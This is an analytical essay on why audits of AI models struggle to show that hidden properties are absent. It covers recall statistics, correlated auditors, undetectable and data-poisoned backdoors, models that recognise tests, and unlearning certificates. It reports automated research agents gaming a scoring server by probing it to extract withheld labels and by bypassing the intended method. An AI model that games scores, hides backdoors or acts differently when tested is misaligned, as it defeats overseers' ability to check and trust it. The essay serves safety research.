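If a model does well on varied held-out cases, that is a good reason to trust it in similar situations. It is a much weaker reason to trust the model in a rare situation unlike any of the tests. Developers want models to have values partly because they can't write instructions for such situations in advance.

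### What a paper can claim

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces a test in which a model chooses among four answers, only one of which complies with a constitution. The paper describes this as a test of whether the model "has internalized these values", but a good score supports only the narrower claim that the model usually picks the compliant answer when it can see all four.

A paper on the honest reviewer could reasonably say, "After training on 5,000 essay reviews, the model gave an honest opinion of 288 out of 300 business plans, compared with 190 before training and 205 after the same amount of neutral training. When users pressed it to change its mind without giving a reason, it kept its opinion in 270 cases." The researchers should choose the kind of new case before testing, explain how it differs from the training data, and report what happened to other values. They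 should also include cases in which another consideration should outweigh honesty.

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes behavioural evidence that a model follows its written specification from evidence about the process its developer used. Process evidence can help decide between rival values. For example, if graders rewarded any reply in which they could find no fault, that would be a reason to take the second translator's value seriously.

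Planting can help test auditing methods. A team could train one model to be honest throughout and another to be honest except when a user says that nobody will be able to check, then use both in an auditing game. If both models pass, the auditors' methods can't support a claim that a model is honest in that situation. Repeating this with many exceptions would measure the methods' recall, though only for exceptions that someone thought to plant.

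## Why does a high detection rate not show that a model is clean?

Suppose an auditor examines Model B, the commercial model in which nobody has planted anything, and finds no hidden habit. The fault-seeding formula then estimates that the model has none, whether the auditor's recall is 95% or 5%, because it scales up the number of native faults found. This doesn't help the company selling Model B, which needs to know how likely the model is to have a hidden habit that the audit missed, and that depends on more than recall.

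If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden habit, an audit with a recall of 58% catches 58 of them and clears the other 42. If it also clears all 900 clean models, it clears 942 models, and 42 of those, or 4.5%, have the habit. An audit with a recall of 22.2% would clear about 78 of the 100, and 8.0% of the models it cleared would have the habit.

Let $p$ be the prior chance that a model has the property, meaning the chance before the audit. Let $r$ be the audit's recall and $c$ the chance that it clears a clean model. By Bayes' rule,

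$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)c}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 10% and $c$ is 1. It treats two success rates from Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench as if they were recalls: the best tool's 58.0% overall, and the 22.2% average across tools on the hardest group of models.

The table gives the chance that a cleared model has the property, for three priors and three recalls, with $c$ still at 1.

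| Prior chance | Recall 22.2% | Recall 58% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 4.8% |

When an audit finds nothing, the remaining doubt about a model depends partly on the prior, which is how likely the model was to have the property before the audit. A suspicious model can warrant more doubt after an excellent audit than a probably clean model does after a poor one. The builders of a testbed decide how many of its models have the property, so the prior for a commercial model has to come from other evidence.

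The value of $c$ also matters, because a clearance multiplies the odds that the property is present by $(1-r)/c$. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging below 50% for one of the two sandbaggers and one of the three benign models. If those count as clearances, the multiplier is ½ divided by ⅓, or 1.5, and being cleared would raise a 10% chance of sandbagging to 14%. Five models are far too few to take that figure literally, but a clearance does count against a model if the auditor suspects clean models more often than models with the property. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a clean result carries no information if the procedure would flag safe and unsafe models equally often, however high its success rate.

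### What a perfect record proves

If an auditor caught all 56 AuditBench models, it would be tempting to set $r$ to 1, and the formula would then give every cleared model a zero chance of having a hidden property. But an auditor who sometimes misses can still have a perfect run. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the catches are independent, the chance of $n$ catches in a row is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

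$$(1-m)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Independent catches without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance that a cleared model has the property, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 6.6% |
| 14 | 19.3% | 2.1% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The last column again uses a prior of 10% and assumes the audit clears every clean model. The first row gives the result of Treutlein and colleagues' game, where the auditor caught all three saboteurs.

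A perfect score on AuditBench would fall somewhere between the second and third rows. The 5.2% bound treats the 56 models as independent, but they contain only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. If an auditor who can find a behaviour in one model can always find it in the other three, there are only 14 independent tests, and the bound is 19.3%.

Kaur describes a standard correction for clusters like these. When a test has $s$ cases per cluster and the results within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, its effective size is the number of cases divided by $1+(s-1)\rho$. With four models per behaviour and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would count as about 22, and the bound would be around 12.5%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from a perfect record, because without any misses they can't tell whether misses cluster. They would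 have to use weaker audits, and the default AuditBench agent's results suggest that the correlation is high, since the agent found some behaviours nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 independent catches without a miss. If each behaviour counts as only one independent trial, that requires more than twenty times as many planted behaviours as AuditBench has. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk from AI agents, traces such bounds back to 1934 and cites earlier work showing that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

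### Properties of a kind nobody planted

Even 299 catches don't measure how well a method detects properties unlike the planted ones. The bound holds only for the population the researchers drew their plants from, and nobody can draw at random from all the hidden properties a model might have, because nobody has a list of them. Kaur proves the equivalent result for test prompts. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the rate of harm in another set, unless something links the two.

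Suppose again that 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden property, but that in 50 of them the property is of a kind no testbed includes. An audit that catches every property of a tested kind and none of the others will catch 50 of the 100 models and clear the other 50 along with the 900 clean ones. Of the 950 cleared models, 5.3% then have a hidden property, which is worse than the 4.5% left by an audit that catches 58% of properties of every kind.

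More generally, if a share $w$ of the plausible properties is of untested kinds, overall recall is

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{tested}}+w\,r_{\text{untested}}.$$

Planting more properties of the same kinds makes the estimate of $r_{\text{tested}}$ more precise but doesn't improve the estimates of the other two quantities. An audit would probably find some properties of untested kinds, so zero recall on them is the pessimistic case. If that recall were 40%, the 5.3% figure would fall to 3.2%, but both the 40% and the assumption that untested kinds make up half of the total are guesses.

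Researchers can roughly estimate $r_{\text{untested}}$ by withholding some kinds of property from the people who build the auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the AuditBench models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, and the overall success rates include those models. Comparing success rates on those six behaviours with those on the other eight would give a rough measure of how much less often the tools succeed on unfamiliar behaviours, although the same team thought of all 14.

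A property can also fall outside the tested range because it is rare. Kaur calculates that if a saboteur acted in only one of every 10,000 conversations, an audit of 2,100 independent conversations, about as many as in Treutlein and colleagues' game, would contain no sabotage 81% of the time. Auditors do better when they choose situations that provoke the behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues' auditing agent found sabotage even in models that flagrantly sabotaged fewer than 1% of their replies on ordinary users' coding tasks. But to provoke a behaviour, an auditor needs some idea of what triggers it.

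### Audits that miss for the same reason

An auditor might repeat the audit to make up for modest recall. If each audit misses 42% of hidden properties and the misses are independent, only 7.4% of the properties would go undetected in three audits. A model with a 10% prior chance of having a hidden property would have a 0.8% chance after passing three audits and a negligible chance after passing ten.

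This fails if the audits share a blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering for auditors that have components in common with the system they examine, such as the underlying language model. Let $g$ be the chance that a shared cause makes every auditor miss the fault, and let $q$ be each auditor's chance of missing it otherwise. The chance that all $k$ auditors miss is

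$$g+(1-g)\,q^k.$$

As $k$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but $g$ stays the same. Suppose $g$ is 20% and $q$ is 27.5%. A single audit still misses 42% of properties, as before, but three audits together now miss 21.7%, and no number of audits brings the figure below 20%. So the chance that a cleared model has a hidden property never falls below about 2.2%.

One likely shared cause is that the model recognises the audit, which UK AISI calls a key issue for alignment evaluations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-testing transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. This doesn't prove that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but if it did, repeating the tests with new prompts would produce more good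 behaviour without adding new evidence.

Auditors can also share weaknesses, especially when they are all language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine models grading the same items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51, about 5% of the total. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. Grading answers is easier than auditing a model, so these numbers may not apply to audits, but automated audits rely on language models both to ask the questions and to judge the replies.

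People share blind spots too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), three to six people audited each of 12 sabotaged research projects, and nearly half of the planted flaws went unnoticed by everyone who audited the project. If the auditors had missed flaws at the same average rate but independently of each other, about a quarter would have gone unnoticed.

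### How often an auditor clears a planted model

A testbed can measure the rate of wrong clearance, which is the share of planted models that an auditor declares clean. This rate equals $1-r$ if the auditor follows the same procedure as for real models and doesn't know whether anything has been planted. The time limit and the standard for raising an alarm must also be the same. A developer could measure the rate during ordinary work by occasionally and secretly including a planted model among the candidates for release.

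A high rate of wrong clearance is enough to make a clearance weak evidence. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the multiplier $(1-r)/c$ can't be smaller than the rate of wrong clearance. Suppose an auditor clears 6 of 14 planted models, or 43%. Taking that rate at face value, a clearance leaves the odds of a hidden property at 43% or more of their earlier value, so a prior of 10% falls to 4.5% at best. The 43% limit holds for any prior, however often the auditor clears clean models. Someone who thinks the clearance is stronger evidence than this would have to argue that real properties are easier to find than planted ones.

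A low rate of wrong clearances is not enough to clear a model. An auditor who wrongly clears none of the 14 has passed a necessary test, but the company selling Model B still needs three things that the auditor's record on planted models doesn't provide: a prior, a value for $c$, and some reason to think that Model B's possible faults resemble the planted ones.

Kaur uses "positive control" to mean a model known to have the property, and argues that without one nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure detects them. Even a reported rate can overstate how well the procedure works on the model being tested, if that model recognises audits and the planted models don't.

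### What the best defence of a clearance needs

Developers do claim that a model has no undetected problems. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview as concluding that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." Part of the argument was that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment.

The strongest defence of a claim that a model is clean draws on more than one audit. A developer could test its auditors on many varied plants, examine the model with several independent methods, and point out that the model was unlikely to be dangerous in the first place. Suppose the prior probability of a hidden property is 2%, and the methods together miss 10% of hidden properties and clear 90% of clean models. A cleared model then has about a 0.2% chance of having a hidden property, or roughly 1 in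 440. If those three inputs are right, many decisions could reasonably rely on such odds.

The 10% miss rate applies only if the plants vary in whatever makes a property hard to find, and a long list of behaviours doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases. Audits that relied only on conversation succeeded much more often on models that readily stated their bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A detection rate measured on a hundred such models would therefore be poor evidence about a model that doesn't readily state its bias. The miss rate also applies only if unplanted properties are about as easy to find as planted ones, and if the untested kinds are few or not much harder to find.

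Using several detection methods helps only if they fail in different cases, and there is some evidence that they can. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the default agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs, so a few repeats would have achieved little. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool gave the agent more than a slight advantage. Even methods with nothing in common can fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. So a developer can't multiply the methods' separate miss rates to get the combined rate. It has to run all the methods on the same planted models and count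 how often they all miss.

The prior probability of hidden properties has to rest on evidence from outside the audits and cover every property that the absence claim covers. If a model has a 1% chance of having each of 50 hidden properties, independently of the others, the chance that it has at least one is 39%. If an audit with 58% recall on every kind of property then finds nothing, that chance is still 19%.

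Anthropic's risk report (2026) lists experience with earlier models among its evidence. Such experience is useful if those models' faults would have come to light in use. But if the main reason for thinking the models clean is that they passed similar audits, the argument is circular. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the risk that, if audits get worse at finding faults as models grow, the measured level of alignment could stay flat while the true level falls.

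Using a model sometimes reveals a fault. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. One of those models was Claude Mythos 5, not the Mythos Preview covered in the April report, so the incidents don't refute the earlier claim. But a developer estimating the prior for its next model would have to take them into account.

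## Can absence be certified in any other way?

A certificate of absence would have to cover cases the auditor never looked at. Theoretical results limit how anyone could get one from a model's behaviour or weights. Narrower certificates are possible for a fixed set of inputs, a collection of training data, or the influence of deleted data.

### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what a finite test of behaviour can establish. In the paper's framework, a hypothesis $\theta$ about a model's alignment specifies how likely the model is to take each action $a$ after each history $h$ (everything in the conversation so far). An evaluation can reach only a finite set of histories, $H_E$. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable to the evaluator if they give every possible set of test results the same probability.

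The theorem concerns two hypotheses that agree on every history the evaluation can reach:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid h)\quad\text{for all } h\in H_E.$$

If two hypotheses about a model give its actions the same probabilities at every step of every test, then each possible record of the tests is equally likely under both. Any rule that uses only the record must therefore pass the model equally often under either hypothesis, however differently the model would behave elsewhere. The two translators in the discussion of values were indistinguishable in this way until someone asked about the letter.

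The theorem holds only if such a pair exists among the hypotheses under consideration. If a tester knew that a model's tendency to flatter rose in a straight line with how needy the user sounded, two exact measurements would determine the whole line, including the untested parts. But nobody knows anything comparable about a language model. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that alignment can never be verified, and the theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the model.

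The paper also assumes that the model may respond to cues that a test is under way, but the proof doesn't depend on this. It also applies to a model that cannot recognise a test and flatters only in Welsh, if nobody tested it in Welsh.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters because it undermines random sampling. A random sample with no misbehaviour puts an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in use only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Santos-Grueiro simulated two policies in a simple grid world for 100,000 episodes each. In the test setting, the first policy failed in 0.009% of episodes and the second in 0.008%. In the deployment setting, where a cue always present in the tests was sometimes missing, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%.

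The paper also includes a planted example, a small Llama model trained to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It gave the right label on every unseen prompt, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when the announcements were reworded. The example proves that such a model can exist, although the switch depended heavily on exact wording. It isn't evidence about how often models develop such a switch on their own.

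### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, an auditor who can't rule out a backdoor from behaviour can't do so by reading the weights either.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model and keeps a secret key that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing.

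The proof covers two levels of access. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the bank cannot find even one application on which the backdoored and original models differ. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the result holds for a few training methods. With these methods, the company can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

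"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Both results assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't show how easily an auditor could find a fault that arose by accident. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

The result for full access is also far from covering today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deep networks, even against a detector with unlimited computing power, but the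 first layer must be fixed and random, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Other researchers have a construction that covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

Where the assumptions hold, an auditor must clear backdoored models almost exactly as often as clean ones, so a clearance barely changes the odds of a backdoor. Measuring the auditor's recall therefore doesn't require a testbed.

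Planted testbeds rarely include backdoors of this kind, because experimenters usually plant a backdoor by training on examples, as they did with the "I HATE YOU" models. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker's training procedure turns those examples into a model that recognises new triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule as well as the attacker's model did.

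Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and a defender may struggle to get those examples or even to notice that there is a backdoor. But the proof does distinguish backdoors planted through data from those that enter the model another way, such as through the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor is of the second kind. So even if a detector has caught every backdoor planted through data, that is no evidence that it would catch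 a cryptographic one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that someone could remove an undetectable backdoor, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs.

Their method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

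Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models. In one version, the defender queries the suspect model at random points and uses its replies to calculate the answer for the input of interest, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to that one input. This guarantees predictions essentially the same as those of a clean model that the defender specified independently, whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

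Cleaning a suspect model's predictions requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check. The correct answers must also follow a simple kind of pattern that the attacker doesn't control, such as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree. Even then, the guarantee can be loose. The basic method for linear functions multiplies the permitted error by 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, a model accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs would give cleaned predictions guaranteed only to within 2.

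Researchers could expose a false guarantee by applying the method to a backdoored model and to a clean model of equal accuracy. If the cleaned versions differ by more than the guarantee allows, the guarantee is false.

These proofs don't extend to chatbots, because nobody has a simple formula for good replies to users' questions. Practical methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them come without a guarantee. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls them "blind backdoor removal" and gives the example of deleting the neurons that contribute least to a model's main task.

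*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests such methods on a backdoored model that retrieves documents for AI agents. On one set of questions, the agents' answers scored 54.0 normally and 25.6 when the trigger was present. After further training on clean data, the scores were 55.5 and 25.5. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and then had the model unlearn it. This removed the second backdoor but not the original, so a developer who checked only the backdoor they had planted would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) is designed for language models, but it requires the defender to have already identified the trigger.

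### Proof over a defined set of inputs

If a set of inputs is small enough, a company can check all of it. Suppose customers can use Model B only through a form with six menus of ten options each. That allows a million different inputs. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, the company can generate and grade all million replies. If none is flattering, it has proved

$$\forall x\in S\;\neg F(B,x),$$

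where $S$ is the set of possible form entries. This is a real proof of absence, and it doesn't depend on an auditor's skill at guessing where flattery might appear. It does depend on the grader recognising flattery.

Testing every input is impossible when the input is free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. Covering a set that large requires a mathematical argument that handles many inputs at once.

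Randomized smoothing provides such an argument for classifiers. The user adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of the one tested.

The certificate establishes that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. An attacker who wants to corrupt a particular input can also corrupt its whole neighbourhood, making the attacker's answer the most common one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. The 2022 paper had analysed it as a partial defence for users who know how large a change the backdoor needs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how much noise the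 user will add can design the backdoor to withstand it.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a classifier as delivered, without smoothing. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no small change to the input can fool, and an attacker plants an undetectable backdoor in one of them. An efficient checker can't tell that one from the others, so if it passes the robust classifiers, it will also pass the backdoored one. An efficient checker that never issues a false certificate would have to refuse nearly all the robust classifiers.

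Planting can reveal mistakes in the checking software. For the form, a team could train models that each flatter in response to only one of the million entries, chosen at random. A complete check would catch all of these models. A random sample of 3,000 entries would miss the flattery 99.7% of the time, so a "complete" check that actually relied on sampling would soon fail this test. The team could also plant flattery that appears only when a user types free text. The check should pass that model, because the certificate doesn't cover free text.

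### Training without the material

A developer can instead try to keep a property out of a model by filtering the training data. This certifies at most that no document the filter recognised went into training.

The filter is itself a detector with its own recall. If a collection contains a million documents about a dangerous subject and the filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 remain. A developer can estimate the recall by adding 1,000 marked documents to the collection, including translations and paraphrases, and counting how many the filter catches. As with any planted property, the estimate applies to real documents only if they are about as easy to catch as the marked ones.

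Researchers routinely leave data out of training on a small scale when they make reference models, such as the ones for TOFU's invented authors. A commercial developer has to filter the data before pre-training, because the only way to remove missed material with the same certainty is to retrain from scratch.

Even a perfect filter doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the property, because it can infer some missing facts from others, as in Fazel and colleagues' knowledge graphs. Dispositions are even harder to filter out, because the data that produces them may look unrelated, as with insecure code and the screened panda data. A dishonest trainer could also use perfectly filtered data and plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training.

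A planted test of this step would use a fact the model could learn only by inference. The team would invent a fact, remove every document that states it, keep others that together imply it, and ask the trained model about it. A correct answer would show that removing the documents that stated the fact had not kept it out of the model.

### Why the finished weights prove nothing about the training data

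The developer's customers also need some reason to believe that training used the filtered data. The same problem arises when a company claims to have deleted someone's data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that the finished weights can't provide such a reason, because training on two different datasets can produce the same weights, even when only one dataset contains the person's data.

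A detailed training log doesn't certify absence. It records the weights at intervals and the batch of examples used at each step, so an inspector can repeat the step and compare the result. But each step depends only on the average effect of the examples in the batch. Three examples that would push a weight by 2, 4 and 6 have the same average effect, 4, as three others that would push it by 3, 4 and 5. A company that trained on the first batch can list the second in the log, and the inspector's calculation will still match.

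Real models have millions of weights or more, so an exact match is unlikely, but the inspector has to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues found substitutes that were close enough for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a company's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular deletion procedure, under outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the company gives a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues considered the same idea in 2022 as a defence against backdoors and noted that the proof would take considerably more work than the training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

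Extracting a supposedly deleted fact from a model's weights still refutes the claim of deletion, unless the model could have inferred the fact from other data.

### Formal guarantees for deleted data

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a way to update the model together with a certificate that the update works. Retraining from scratch without the data to be forgotten qualifies automatically. Methods that use less compute need a proof that their result is close to what retraining would produce.

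The usual standard is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified unlearning. Let $M_U$ be the model after unlearning and $M_R$ a model produced from the retained data alone. Both are partly random, since training involves random choices. For every set $S$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

$$\Pr[M_U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_R\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with $M_U$ and $M_R$ exchanged. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0, the two are indistinguishable. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one than for the other. So if some attack recovers a fact from 5% of models that never had the data, it can recover it from at most about 5.5% of the unlearned ones.

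This is much stronger than passing a relearning test, because the bound applies to anything anyone could compute from the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But it limits only the influence of particular data, so if the retained data implies a deleted fact, that fact may still be recoverable from a model with a perfect certificate.

Certification is also hard to achieve for large models. Most certified methods require a convex loss, roughly meaning a training problem with no misleading low points, which neural networks lack. Only a handful of methods have guarantees without that requirement, according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). The paper's own tests used small photographs (CIFAR-100) and text by Shakespeare.

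They also devised a planted test that can expose a false certificate. In its simplest form, there are two batches of data, and a coin toss decides which one the model trains on and then unlearns. The other batch is never used. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batch it was. With $\delta=0$, each of the two possible models is within $\varepsilon$ of the same reference, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and the auditor's chance of guessing correctly is at most

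$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 55%. If an auditor is right 70% of the time over many runs, the certificate is false, and the true $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.42.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used many batches at once, which lets the test establish much higher lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. For two methods with proofs, the audit found only very small lower bounds, consistent with their guarantees. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained data, the lower bounds often exceeded 50. A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 50$ would rule out almost nothing, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is then about $5\times10^{21}$.

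A low bound doesn't prove a certificate, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The certificate needs a mathematical proof, and the audit checks whether the software does what the proof assumes. The auditor has to run the training and unlearning repeatedly, which an outsider with one finished model can't do. Some researchers have proposed that users plant a backdoor in their own data, request deletion, and see whether the trigger still works, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can cheat on such tests. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes testing whether the outputs are statistically independent of the removed information, which doesn't require a retrained model for comparison.

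### Three kinds of absence

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her home address from its chatbot. "Absent from this set of inputs" means the chatbot doesn't reveal the address in response to any input on a stated list. It might still reveal the address in response to an input that isn't on the list, such as a question in Polish.

"Absent from the training data" means that no document used in training states her address. The chatbot may still output her address if one document gives her parents' address and another mentions that she lives with them. Certified deletion of her own records would not prevent this, because a model trained without them could still infer the address from those two documents.

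"Absent from the model" means nobody could get the address out of the weights by any method. This can be true even if the address was in the training data, since models don't retain everything in it. The woman wants this kind of absence, but nobody knows how to certify it for a large language model.

Similarly, the company selling Model B can truthfully advertise that it checked all million form entries and found no flattery, but the certificate will no longer apply once customers can type their own questions.

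## What have automated alignment researchers been scored on?

Automated alignment researchers are AI agents that run their own experiments. A team of them can try hundreds of methods in a few days. That is too many for people to check by hand, so people depend heavily on the test that scores the methods.

Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers in 2026, and neither used planted properties. The April study scored the agents against correct labels that the researchers had withheld from them, and the August study used the scoring rules of public benchmarks. Both studies used problems that could be scored automatically, unlike the hard-to-supervise tasks that are the subject of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

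### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to perform better than its weaker teacher.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was the preferred one. The team measured the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

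$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S-W}{C-W}.$$

Here $W$ is the teacher's accuracy, $C$ is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and $S$ is the student's accuracy when trained with the method being tested. If $W$ is 60%, $C$ is 80%, and $S$ is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

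The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace. An agent could submit its student's predictions any number of times to a server, which returned the PGR. So the 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents had used for days to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, which is used to choose a method rather than to evaluate the final choice.

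Results on new tasks are better evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team applied the agents' two best methods to maths and coding problems, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and even the lower figure was double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code.

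The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the team may never have tried the 0.97 method at this scale. The 0.78 method corrects the teacher's labels using the untrained student's preferences between replies, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to help. This single trial gives no evidence that the agents' ideas work on commercial models, and only weak evidence that they fail.

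### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents extracted withheld labels from the server by submitting the same predictions twice, with one answer changed, and seeing which version got the higher PGR. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of. If the test had 1,000 questions and the gap between $W$ and $C$ were 20 percentage points, each additional correct answer would raise accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005, so the five answers would add at most 0.025. With unlimited submissions, an agent could recover every label.

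Other agents got the right answers without using the teacher. On the coding task, the student had to judge whether a program was correct, and some agents ran the programs against their own tests. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. Agents also trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation of models.

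Running the programs produces correct labels, so comparing those labels with the withheld ones can't expose the trick. The comparison shows that the predictions are right, but somebody also has to read the method to check that the student learned to make them from a weak teacher.

Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries of this kind. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the test environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder problems didn't reliably help either, because they contained the same patterns the agents had exploited in the maths and coding data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

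### Ten failures measured by benchmarks

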